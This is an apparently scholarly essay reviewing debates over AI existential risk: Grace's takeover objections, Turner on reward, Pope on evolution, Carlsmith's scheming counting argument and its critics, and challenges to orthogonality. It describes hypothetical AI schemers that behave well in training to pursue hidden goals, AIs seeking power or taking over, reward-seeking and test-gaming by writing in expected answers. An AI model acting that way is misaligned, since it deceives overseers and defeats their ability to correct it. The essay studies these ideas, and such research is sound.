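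An AI's power would also depend on what society allows it to do. If it can't own property or vote, and its wages go to its owner, its work may empower other people but not the AI. Grace concedes that AIs will probably be better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating with each other. Her argument therefore counts mainly against a sudden takeover by a few slightly superhuman machines. The total amount of AI also matters. Systems that together are slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems equal to a million human civilizations probably could.

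Grace also asks whether trying to take control would be worthwhile. She gives the example of her own wish for good romance. Controlling the universe might help with that if it took no effort or resources, but it would take so much of both that the idea is laughable. An AI might find it easier, but it would have to be easy enough to turn a ridiculous plan into the best one available. Shulman had set out this comparison with the alternatives in 2010, and pointing out that power is useful doesn't settle it.

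Jenner and Treutlein mostly set aside the question of slightly superhuman AI because they expect people to go on to build much more capable systems. Other readers added that collaboration won't remain a human advantage, since AIs can copy themselves and work in groups of any size.

A commenter on their reply objected that the level of ability needed for a takeover will rise too. Fewer than 200 Spanish soldiers began the conquest of the Inca Empire, and with modern weapons, even fewer could do it. But no single soldier can take over a country today, because everyone else has modern weapons too. If humans improve their safeguards and use AIs to watch other AIs, each AI may do best by working within the rules. Military coups often fail because the plotters can't trust one another, and AIs that planned one might have the same problem.

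One of the two authors agreed that their response hadn't dealt with this well, and gave two reasons to stay worried. AI might improve too quickly for society to adapt, or people might legally own everything but find it increasingly hard to get the results they want, even if no AI breaks the law and the AIs are bad at cooperating against humans. The second possibility is more troubling for Grace's position because it requires neither sudden progress nor a conspiracy. It also has little to do with instrumental convergence, since it resembles Ngo's case of AIs that receive power without seeking it. Whether AIs could conspire is still an important question, since copies of the same model with the same goals might trust one another far more than soldiers do.

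### Does the argument also condemn corporations?

Finally, Grace repeats the entire argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals, and pressure from competitors makes them do so more effectively. Nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals humanity would want, and one that cares only about revenue may harm society once it has enough influence. Large corporations can also do far more than any individual. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to wipe out humanity.

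She anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, and that corporations are not clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. If so, she says, the original argument needs to mention these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

Jenner and Treutlein give essentially this reply. A corporation contains only a small part of humanity, its members only partly share its aims, and coordinating them gets harder as it grows. They see no clear way for a corporation to become more powerful than everyone else combined, whereas they expect AI to keep improving beyond that point. One commenter, more wary of corporations, argued that because companies are the ones racing to build advanced AI, someone who had warned 500 years ago that corporations would end up endangering life on Earth might turn out to have been right.

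AIs do differ from corporations, since a company that wanted to harm its employees would need many of them to help, while an AI could use copies of itself. But Grace is right that this has to be part of the argument. Bad goals and a desire for power are not enough for a catastrophe if the system still needs the cooperation of the people it would harm, so the argument has to show that AIs will stop needing it before people have learned to give them acceptable goals.

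## 2022 to 2026: objections from how neural networks learn

The classic arguments mostly concern what kinds of minds are possible. From 2022, several machine learning researchers objected that an AI's mind will be trained, not picked from the space of possible minds, so predicting its goals requires asking what training tends to produce. The researchers who made this case at the greatest length were Quintin Pope, Nora Belrose and Alex Turner, who was becoming critical of his own theorems about power.

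A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In gradient descent, the usual training method, a program measures how bad an output was and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the output better. After enough of these steps the network can be very capable, even though nobody has written down a goal and installed it.

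### Does training on reward create a desire for reward?

Textbooks on reinforcement learning often say the agent's job is to get as much reward as possible. Bostrom concluded in *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning tends to produce machines that wirehead by pursuing the reward signal itself. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this view confuses what a training method does with the trained agent's goals.

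One of the simplest such methods, called REINFORCE, changes the weights θ after each action by

α × *R* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*).

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network takes action *a* in situation *s*, the term with ∇ is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, α is a step size and *R* is the reward. For example, a robot with a single weight *w* might pick up trash with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*w*</sup>), which is 50 percent when *w* starts at 0. If α is 1 and the robot picks up some trash, a reward of 1 raises the probability to 62 percent and a reward of 2 raises it to 73 percent. The reward sets the size of the change whether or not the robot knows that reward exists.

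Turner's example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the person mostly learns to like pizza and evenings with friends. An AI agent early in training might think about reward while it puts trash away, but it might equally think about the blue wall behind the trash can, and Turner sees no reason to single out the thought about reward.

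Turner points out that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors agents that seek the goal or seek red things as much as agents that seek reward. Some theorems guarantee an optimal policy, but they assume an agent that tries everything. By their logic, a person would have to cross the world to take cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough.

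Turner then uses instrumental convergence to argue that wireheading is less likely. A robot that cares about tidy rooms, and understands that pressing its own reward button would make it care about buttons instead, has a reason to leave the button alone. Pope added in a footnote that the robot would probably still want to control the button so that nobody else could change its values. The argument therefore leaves the robot a reason for a different kind of misbehavior.

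Some people do care about reward for its own sake, and Turner admits that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. In 2023 he narrowed the essay's scope to a particular family of training methods. Ngo had drawn a similar lesson in 2020, but he thought Turner stated it far too strongly and overestimated how many researchers had made the mistake.

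Turner made a larger concession in December 2025. He had assumed that an agent acquires other interests before it learns what reward is. But a language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. He now considers reward-seeking AI more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He distinguishes reward-seeking from the common case of a model passing a programming test by writing in the expected answers, which shows that the model has found an unintended way to score well but not that it values the score.

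These corrections don't change the central point that we can't infer an AI's goals from its reward function. But this gives us no reason to expect good goals. Yudkowsky also holds that training an AI hard on an exact target does not make that target its goal. He expects the AI to acquire some arbitrary goal instead, while Turner expects a goal close to the activities that earned reward. Yudkowsky relies heavily on human evolution to support his expectation.

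### Is human evolution a guide to AI training?

Natural selection favored whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but people don't try to maximize their number of descendants. They want food, sex and friendship, and they use contraception. Yudkowsky regards human evolution as the one known case in which a powerful selection process produced a general intelligence, and that intelligence ended up with goals that differ from what the process selected for.

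Pope criticized the comparison in March 2023 in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a long reply to a podcast interview. He put the chance of doom at about 5 percent. He divides any learning system into three levels.

| Level | In humans | In AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
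| Applies it to the present situation | Brain activity | Network activity |

Evolution works on the top level and gradient descent on the middle one. Evolution could give people a brain that rewards them for eating sugar and fat, but it could not directly edit what they came to want. Our distant ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not attach a desire to it. But an AI that learns from human writing will have a concept of human values.

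Yudkowsky's favorite example is ice cream, which didn't exist when human tastes evolved but which people now prefer to the foods those tastes evolved for. This resembles a system that behaved well in training and badly after release. Pope answers that each person learns what to like during their own life. A Stone Age hunter and a modern child are two separate training runs of the same learning process on different data, so their tastes differ. The child likes ice cream because eating it was rewarding. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, but admits this is hard when the reward comes from another network that nobody fully understands.

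Pope also rejects Yudkowsky's picture of humans as a dot in a vast space of minds. In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 independent quantities, although the network had nearly 30 million weights. Pope infers that the networks produced by training occupy a tiny part of the space of possible networks. Since the most capable ones learn mostly from human text, that part should lie closer to us than Yudkowsky's picture suggests. This is a good reply to an argument from the size of the space, but a network can represent the world as people do without sharing their values.

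Yudkowsky called the post "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point. Pope offered a passage on whether current AIs improve themselves, and said he most wanted an answer about evolution. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had misread him on self-improvement, and complained that critics should address his written arguments rather than a talk for beginners. Pope had answered one of those written arguments seven months earlier, but that answer received much less attention.

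The following month, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) addressed a second use of the analogy. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect it often point out that humans went from stone tools to spacecraft very quickly by evolutionary standards.

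Pope attributes that jump to culture. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one. Before culture, nearly all of this learning was lost when the learner died. If people pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture accumulates knowledge roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Pope argues that AI developers don't discard learning on this scale, so AI can't make a comparable jump by starting to preserve it. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because its owners used landmines as hubcaps, a failure from which other carmakers can learn nothing. He still thinks AI could advance very quickly by doing AI research or gathering its own data, but he expects those jumps to be smaller and easier to study in advance.

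The essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that explaining one development in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether, because by that standard we would have to discard most reasoning from past cases. He also finds little comfort in the idea that ancient and modern humans are separate training runs, because it implies that a system's goals depend heavily on the details of its data and circumstances, which developers will keep changing.

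Pope replied that a past case is informative only if the same causes play the same role in the new one. Another critic doubted his history because animals had ways to pass on learning, including imitation, long before humans. In some regions of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the cells respond both when it acts and when it watches another do the same. If passing on more learning was such a large advantage, it is odd that animals did not evolve to do so earlier. Perhaps the decisive event was the start of culture as a new kind of evolution, which would make sudden jumps seem more likely.

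Others questioned whether evolution failed at all, since there are about 8 billion humans and at most 300,000 chimpanzees. A reader answered that many rich countries now have too few births to replace their populations.

Pope has shown that we can't use human evolution to predict how well a trained network will behave in new situations. Evolution can still serve as a counterexample to the general claim that selecting for something produces a mind that wants it, and Turner uses it this way in his essay on reward.

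### The counting argument for scheming

In late 2023 Carlsmith published *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether training might produce an AI that behaves well only to achieve some later goal. The idea combines the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. If an AI can have almost any long-term goal, and almost any such goal gives it a reason to avoid being modified and to gain its developers' trust, then AIs with very different goals would all behave well in training.

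Carlsmith defines "schemer" more narrowly than everyday use does. A schemer is an AI that does well in training because this serves a goal that extends beyond the "episode", the stretch of activity over which training scores it. An AI that lies because its trainers accidentally rewarded lying is therefore not necessarily a schemer.

The strict counting argument runs as follows.

1. An AI that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
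2. A schemer can get high reward with a very wide range of goals.
3. So there are "more" schemers with high reward than non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith prefers a hazy version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training would avoid them all. Carlsmith grants that this is "not especially principled", but thinks some form of the counting argument underlies most other reasons to expect scheming.

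### An argument that networks can't learn to add

In February 2024 Belrose and Pope replied with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They construct a parallel argument about overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A network that learns the real pattern must give specific answers to new questions, while one that overfits can answer them in any way. By this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so training should produce one.

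Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every problem is

19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> ≈ 10<sup>430,100,828</sup>.

Even when the 992 training problems are all answered correctly, there are about 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> ways to answer the rest. The share of these that gets even half of the new problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet real networks learn to add. Larger networks usually do better, although by this reasoning they should do worse because they can represent more wrong functions.

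Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that neural networks can represent bad solutions, which fit the training data but fail on new data. They found such solutions by rewarding networks for failure on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and close to chance on new data. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent accuracy on new data, even though many bad solutions were close to the one it found.

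Carlsmith's defenders replied that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted settings of the network's weights. Training adjusts the weights, and many settings can compute the same function. Suppose a thousand functions fit the training data. One of them is ordinary addition, which a million settings compute, while only ten settings compute each of the other 999. A random choice among functions would pick addition 0.1 percent of the time, but a random choice among settings would pick it 99 percent of the time. The researcher Evan Hubinger said that his counting arguments had always concerned weight settings, or an idealized theory that assigns higher probability to shorter programs.

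Steven Byrnes explained why counting programs favors simple rules. If programs are 100 bits long, a rule that takes up 20 bits leaves 80 free and appears in 2<sup>80</sup> programs, while a rule that takes up 30 bits appears in only 2<sup>70</sup>, about a thousandth as many. This advantage for simple rules explains why networks generalize, but Byrnes thinks it also favors schemers. "Pursue whatever goal happens to be in memory" is a shorter instruction than "pursue this particular helpful goal", and an AI able to scheme would behave well in training under either.

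This answers the example of addition, but nobody has done the new count. In a 2024 essay that grew out of a draft by Belrose and Pope, Turner argued that it would require estimating what share of the possible weight settings leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. Hubinger agreed that researchers don't understand these settings well enough to make that estimate. Turner therefore thought the existing arguments provided almost no evidence that a language model with only light further training would become a schemer. He said this conclusion did not cover AIs that people deliberately train to act independently.

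Byrnes's comparison also leaves out the extra computation that scheming requires. A schemer has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling, and gradient descent may be more likely to produce networks that don't need to do this. Byrnes accepts that this is a reason to expect less scheming, but suspects that it is a very weak one.

### Equally likely under which description?

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which says to treat all outcomes as equally likely unless there is a reason to favor some of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how the outcomes are divided up. Treating "it happens" and "it doesn't" as the only two outcomes gives any event a 50 percent chance. Treating every orientation of a falling die as equally likely implies that dice will often come to rest on their corners.

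A LessWrong post of May 2026 uses a puzzle named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand to illustrate the problem. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle of radius 1, with its corners touching the circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.

- Pick the two endpoints at random. Put one of them at a corner of the triangle. The chord is longer than a side only if the other endpoint falls on the arc between the two remaining corners, which is 1/3 of the circle.
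- Pick a random distance from the center, between 0 and 1, and draw the chord at a right angle to the radius there. The chord is longer than a side if the distance is less than 1/2, so the probability is 1/2.
- Pick the chord's midpoint at random from the area of the circle. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls inside a smaller circle of radius 1/2. The small circle has (1/2)² of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

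Each method treats a different thing as equally likely, and the question doesn't determine which method to use. The post argues that the share of friendly goals likewise depends on how we describe the space of goals, and that to choose a description we have to study the process that generates AIs.

A commenter answered that the choice of description hardly matters here, because friendly goals are rare under nearly every description that doesn't have a great deal of specific information built into it. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments", but the commenter's point has some force. Bertrand's answers differ by only a factor of two, and even a thousandfold difference, such as one in a trillion under one description and one in a billion under another, would leave friendly goals rare.

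The author had a better answer from biology. Hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution made legs common because they were useful. As with Garfinkel's airplane windows, a rare possibility can be the normal result of a process that favors it. The same is true of addition, since functions that add correctly are rare under almost any simple count of functions.

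By the end, their views were fairly close. The commenter thought that the count gives very low starting odds, but that nearly all the work is finding out how training changes those odds. The author agreed that counting gives some evidence, and that this evidence gets weaker the further the count is from how people really train AIs.

### Does a network contain a goal to count?

Someone might defend indifference by applying it only to whatever is most fundamental, as the philosopher Michael Huemer suggests. If an AI's goal explains its behavior, we could spread our probabilities evenly over goals but not over behaviors. The argument about scheming would then survive, while the argument about overfitting would fail. This defense requires what Carlsmith calls a "goal slot", a part of the AI that holds its goal and whose contents could be replaced without changing the rest of the AI. Yudkowsky's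 early picture of an agent had such a part.

Belrose and Pope doubt that trained networks will keep a goal separate from their knowledge and skills. They quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that this separation is inefficient because the system has to learn facts and skills that would matter only for goals it doesn't have. By this argument, training for particular tasks should favor shortcuts that mix the goal with the method. In Belrose and Pope's view, a network learns many habits, triggered by different situations, and people describe the pattern as a goal.

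They add that a system might not pursue even an explicit internal target. Suppose a hospital program asks a language model for *N* treatment plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. With a huge *N*, it would find plans that fool the scorer, such as one in which the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It would not start to blackmail the hospital into canceling operations.

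The example shows that searching hard for a high score need not produce a schemer, but it is less reassuring about safety, since the patients still go untreated. It also describes a program that only ranks suggestions, while the dispute is about AIs that plan.

Carlsmith objected that explicit goals explain a lot of human behavior. Someone buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to be in New York, and an AI that reasons about its aims this way has a goal in a fairly strong sense. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AIs had goals only as a manner of speaking. One of the two critics later wrote that they had not meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. This makes their doubt about the goal slot weaker than it first appears, because scheming requires only one stable long-term aim, even if a slot where one goal could be swapped for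 another may be unlikely.

### Bob's dinner and the history of overfitting

Carlsmith welcomed the essay and accepted that his argument was not rigorous, but he didn't think the overfitting example refuted the hazy version. Suppose we know only that Bob ate at a restaurant on Saturday, in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to think he probably had Chinese food, and if he was equally likely to choose any restaurant, the probability is 91 percent. Then we learn that he went golfing last week, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the cinema, but that is little reason to doubt that he had Chinese food.

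Carlsmith argues that it was likewise reasonable to worry about overfitting before anyone had tried large networks. Their ability to generalize is evidence against scheming only if the tendency that prevents overfitting also prevents scheming. If that tendency is a preference for simple functions, a schemer with a simple goal might satisfy it.

The analogy supports taking scheming seriously before the evidence comes in. But the "ways to be a schemer" don't come already divided into sensible units, as Bob's restaurants do. Carlsmith agreed that direct evidence about what gradient descent favors would matter much more than the count, and said he would happily give counting less attention once people had that evidence. He also pointed out that his report contains two arguments that depend on the path training takes. In one, a network picks up a long-term goal more or less by accident, and only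 later understands its situation well enough to see that good behavior serves that goal.

Another reader objected that networks generalize today because people worked hard to make them do so. Early networks presumably overfitted until researchers found ways around the problem, and the first AIs capable of scheming might likewise scheme until researchers learned to prevent it. The reader admitted to knowing little about the history, and larger networks tend to generalize better, which suggests that part of the solution came without special effort. The objection is still important because researchers could detect overfitting as soon as they tested a network on new examples, and then try again, whereas a successful schemer would pass its tests.

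### The agent that ran past the coin

Both sides cite an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of learning to collect the coin. The problem went away when the researchers placed the coin at random in just a couple of percent of training games.

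People worried about AI consider the first half more important, because the agent played competently while pursuing something its trainers had not intended, and they could not have detected this from its training score. Real training may contain many such ambiguities, and developers can only correct for the ones they think of.

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay stressed that the fix had worked with only a few altered games. Countless strange rules would have fitted both the original games and the altered ones, such as a rule that reached the coin in exactly those positions and did something else elsewhere. If the number of rules determined what the network learned, the fix should have failed. The commenter argued that it worked because "go to the coin" is simpler than the alternatives. Another commenter replied that even after giving simple rules more weight, those that generalize as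 we want are still vastly outnumbered. The first asked why the same argument didn't rule out image recognition, or chatbots that follow instructions in languages their instruction training hardly covered.

The first commenter made the stronger case about ordinary learning. But Byrnes noted that the coin agent was far too simple to scheme. It could not reason that collecting coins now would let it do something else later. The experiment is good evidence that a little varied data can correct a mistaken goal in an agent that isn't trying to hide it, but it doesn't show whether this also works for an agent that is.

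### Is the whole case a counting argument?

Gyges makes the sharpest version of the criticism in *Counting Arguments and AI*, which compares the case for doom with creationism. Creationists calculate that at most one in 10<sup>77</sup> possible proteins works and conclude that evolution could never have found one. They overlook that selection keeps each useful change and that working proteins resemble one another. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96 percent alike, so one can easily evolve into the other.

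Gyges finds the same mistake in a 2024 paper by van Rooij and colleagues, which argues that no machine could learn to hold a human conversation because a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10<sup>270</sup> possible situations. Similar reasoning would imply that autocorrect cannot work.

According to Gyges, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has relied on this reasoning since 2008. Gyges cites Yudkowsky's essays on the size of mind design space and a later statement from the institute that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however people train it. Gyges objects that developers never pick a mind at random, because they start from existing systems and human data. Gyges also considers the institute inconsistent because it accepts that the space of minds has enough structure to push different minds toward power, but doesn't look for structure that would help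 people find safe ones.

The charge fits some passages well. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that an AI would get unintended goals "because there are many ways to perform well in training". But Gyges is wrong to treat counting as the whole case. Yudkowsky had already agreed with Geraschenko that the size of mind space isn't a sufficient argument by itself, and his comparison with evolution, whatever its faults, is about what a training process does. Ngo's and Carlsmith's earlier arguments also rest on claims about training and incentives. Gyges concedes that something nonhuman could easily differ from us more than a crab does, and that research could go badly wrong if developers misjudge how big a step they have taken.

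### When good behavior proves little

The comparison with overfitting breaks down at one point, which probability theory makes clear. Let *S* mean that an AI is a schemer, *N* that it is not, and *D* that it behaved well in training. Then

P(*S* | *D*) / P(*N* | *D*) = [P(*S*) / P(*N*)] × [P(*D* | *S*) / P(*D* | *N*)].

The first factor on the right is the odds before we look at the AI's behavior, and the second is how much the behavior should change them. A network that has only memorized sums will fail new ones, so a good result on new sums makes the second factor tiny and nearly rules out memorization. A perfect schemer behaves as well as an honest AI, so the second factor is 1 and good behavior doesn't change the odds.

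Everything then depends on the first factor, which the counting argument was meant to supply. The strict form of the argument fails because a count of goals doesn't show how often gradient descent reaches each of them. The hazy form gives a reason not to dismiss scheming in advance, but it can't support a high probability. Less perfect schemers would probably give themselves away, as Garfinkel expected early attempts at deception to do.

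Belrose and Pope go further and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming can't justify so low a figure, because it only returns us to whatever we should have thought without the argument. They also need positive evidence that training avoids schemers, and they give it only briefly. They say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard. They also say that networks prefer functions whose output changes gradually, while a schemer has to change its behavior suddenly in response to a subtle cue. The first point is much weaker now that language models write out long chains of reasoning before they act. The second may be right, but chatbots already refuse one request and grant another that differs by a few words, so training can evidently produce abrupt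 changes when the data require them.

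## 2019 to 2026: orthogonality questioned again

The argument about scheming starts from the idea that a very capable AI could have almost any long-term goal. Since 2019, several philosophers and forum writers have questioned that idea again. How much their objections achieve depends on which form of the orthogonality thesis they affect. To refute the weak form, a critic has to show that some workable goal is incompatible with high intelligence. The strong form is easier to refute, because it is false if an odd goal makes an agent harder to build, or less effective, than the goal itself requires.

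### From "possible" to "likely"

A 2022 essay on the EA Forum argues that people who worry about AI often move between three claims without noticing:

- Almost any goal can in theory go together with high intelligence.
- There is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly.
- Intelligence and goals have almost no connection, so AI is almost certain to be unfriendly.

According to the essay, the claim about theory is trivial and the claim about a substantial chance is plausible. Near-certain unfriendliness is much harder to defend, but people challenged on it can fall back on the claim about theory and later carry on as before.

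The name "orthogonality" may contribute to the confusion, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 modestly capable AIs share our goals, and 990 out of 1,000 highly capable ones do. This is consistent with the weak thesis, because some AIs at each level of capability share our goals and some don't. Yet learning that one of these AIs was highly capable would be strong evidence that it shared our goals.

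The author ran two small polls on how people understand the thesis. In one, 14 of 16 people said it implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In the other, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose an answer about theoretical possibility. Published examples are better evidence. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, in a paper on food supplies after a global catastrophe, cite Bostrom when they call an AI's goals "essentially arbitrary". Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked in a comment why anyone should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason. That is a counting argument, and like the counting argument for scheming, it needs support from facts about training.

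The charge mostly doesn't apply to Bostrom's own paper, which limits the thesis to what is possible in principle. His remark about how easy it would be to build an AI that calculates pi even implies that some goals are more likely than others. But his description of axes along which agents "can freely vary" makes it easy to imagine developers picking a goal at random.

Armstrong wrote that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals an agent could have. The critic thinks most readers will take this to mean that one goal is about as likely as another, although the word "could" makes it a claim about what is possible. A better complaint is that Armstrong argues mainly against the view that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a small set of goals. Someone can reject that view and still expect a strong correlation between intelligence and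 goals.

The critic suggests several ways a correlation might arise. Nearly all developers want an AI that people can live with, and giving it suitable goals may be no harder than giving it other goals. Copying human brains may be the easiest route to advanced AI. Or a machine may be unable to model social behavior well without some real sense of social responsibility. Only the last would undermine the strong thesis. The others concern what people will build, which neither form of the thesis covers.

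### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the case for existential risk to two premises:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about losing control, it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities extended beyond the human level. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

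Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't fix the argument. If the word means far exceeding humans in virtually every domain, an intelligent AI should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, as people can. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could think it over and stop. If "intelligence" means only the instrumental kind, the premise about control becomes doubtful. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any person but knows nothing beyond the board, and Müller and Cannon ask how such a system would ever come to consider the rest of the world. They accept that a purely instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly.

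Cannon presented the paper to LessWrong in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, hoping that readers would catch mistakes. In reply to one critic, the authors explained that they were disputing the claim that AI is an existential risk, not the claim that it can be dangerous. They doubted Omohundro's argument that an AI with a modest goal could become a threat to everyone.

The mathematician Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In 2019 he had reviewed the objections to orthogonality and instrumental convergence. He considered goals that refer to the agent itself, the difficulty of defining a goal in terms of physics, moral realism, and the messiness of human motives. None seemed decisive to him, but he thought they called for some caution about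 predictions.

In his 2021 reply, he agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and sometimes would. But a paperclip maximizer that considered preserving ecosystems instead would judge the change by how many paperclips it would produce and, like Gandhi with the pill, nearly always refuse. He allows for exceptions like those of Omohundro and Bostrom. For example, a stronger AI might kidnap the machine, threaten to destroy it unless it adopts a new goal, and promise a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The machine would then give up its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

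The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips by some more fundamental measure. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximizing paperclips, only of making them until it found something worthier. This answer protects the thesis from any such counterexample. Whenever an AI seems to change its goal, one can say afterwards that its original goal allowed for the change, just as one can invent a utility function for a robot that twitches. The answer therefore doesn't help us predict which AIs will change.

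Müller and Cannon also objected that an AI built to win at Go is supposedly able to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but unable to think that killing everyone is bad. Häggström distinguishes considering a thought from accepting it. A superintelligence could consider any thought we can, but greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim that killing everyone is bad may be false. If it means "causes more suffering", the machine could accept the claim and still try to win at Go.

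Häggström's reply works for an agent that judges everything by one fixed goal, but Müller and Cannon doubt that a general intelligence would be such an agent. Their objection to the argument for risk as a whole is weaker. Carlsmith's version of that argument, from the same year, doesn't require general intelligence as they understand it, only systems that plan well and outperform people at tasks that bring power. Such a system could be dangerous even if it were bad at questioning its goals. It is fair to ask whether a system with those skills would also question its goals, but distinguishing two senses of "intelligence" doesn't answer that.

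### Would a superintelligence see what is right?

In 2023 a blogger on the EA Forum argued that they do. The argument has three steps:

1. There are moral facts, for example that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.
2. A sufficiently intelligent AI would discover them.
3. A fully rational agent would then act on them.

The blogger supports the second step by comparing moral facts with others that no instrument can detect. An AI that took over the world would surely know calculus, and that there can't be a married bachelor, so the blogger sees no reason it would miss the facts about what matters. The blogger grants that we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer, but adds that we can also imagine a brilliant reasoner who rejects evolution, and we don't expect a superintelligence to do that. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly argues that the machine would have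 to master human moral philosophy to deceive people, yet never use that knowledge to question its own goal. Aaronson writes, "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial."

The blogger puts moral realism at 85 percent and the orthogonality thesis at about 50 percent. These figures are consistent. For example, giving each of the other two steps an 80 percent chance would put the whole argument at 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 54 percent. But the blogger also tries to raise the 85 percent with a wager, arguing that if there are no moral facts then nothing matters, so we may as well assume that there are some. The blogger gives this wager an even chance of working, and so halves the remaining 15 percent and concludes that moral realism is 92.5 percent likely. This is a mistake, because a wager can at best give people a reason to act as if moral realism is true, while the AI's behavior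 would depend on whether it is true. The wager is also nearly the same argument that Yudkowsky made in 1997 and later abandoned.

The standard reply, which Bostrom gave in 2012, is that skill at prediction and planning need not include an ability to see moral facts or obey them. One commenter, who seemed sympathetic to moral realism, made the point by distinguishing procedural rationality, which means weighing the evidence and avoiding contradictions, from substantive rationality, which means responding correctly to what there is reason to do. Parfit's man who doesn't mind future agony on Tuesdays may be perfectly rational in the procedural sense and still be crazy. The commenter compared possible beliefs to a huge spider's web with many centers, each a consistent set of views. Reasoning moves a thinker toward the nearest center, and nothing marks out the true one. The blogger answered that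 reasoning can reveal new truths as well as tidy up old beliefs.

Neither can show that the other is wrong about what reasoning is, but the comparison with mathematics favors the commenter. If a planner gets its calculus wrong, its plans will fail, which gives both the planner and its developers a reason to correct the mistake, but a moral mistake need not stop a plan to make paperclips from working.

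This objection is more ambitious than the others because, if correct, it would refute even the weak thesis for fully rational agents. Even then, people might still not be safe. The blogger concludes that if a superintelligence found that killing us was objectively right, we should be killed.

### What a replaceable goal would cost

Other critics ask whether an agent's goals can be separated from the rest of its mind, leaving morality aside. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge discusses only orthogonality at runtime, where a single AI can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. He distinguishes this from orthogonality in design, where people can build an AI for any goal.

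An AI could switch goals easily if it had a separate model of the world, a planner and a reward function. Changing the reward function would lead the same planner to make different plans. But planning from scratch is slow. If a delivery robot has four possible moves at each step and looks ten steps ahead, it has about a million (4<sup>10</sup>) sequences to consider. A network trained for one delivery route can pick the next move in a single pass and ignore everything that doesn't affect the route, but what it has learned may be useless for another route. Millidge sees a trade-off between efficiency and generality, in which fully replaceable goals require a lot of computation.

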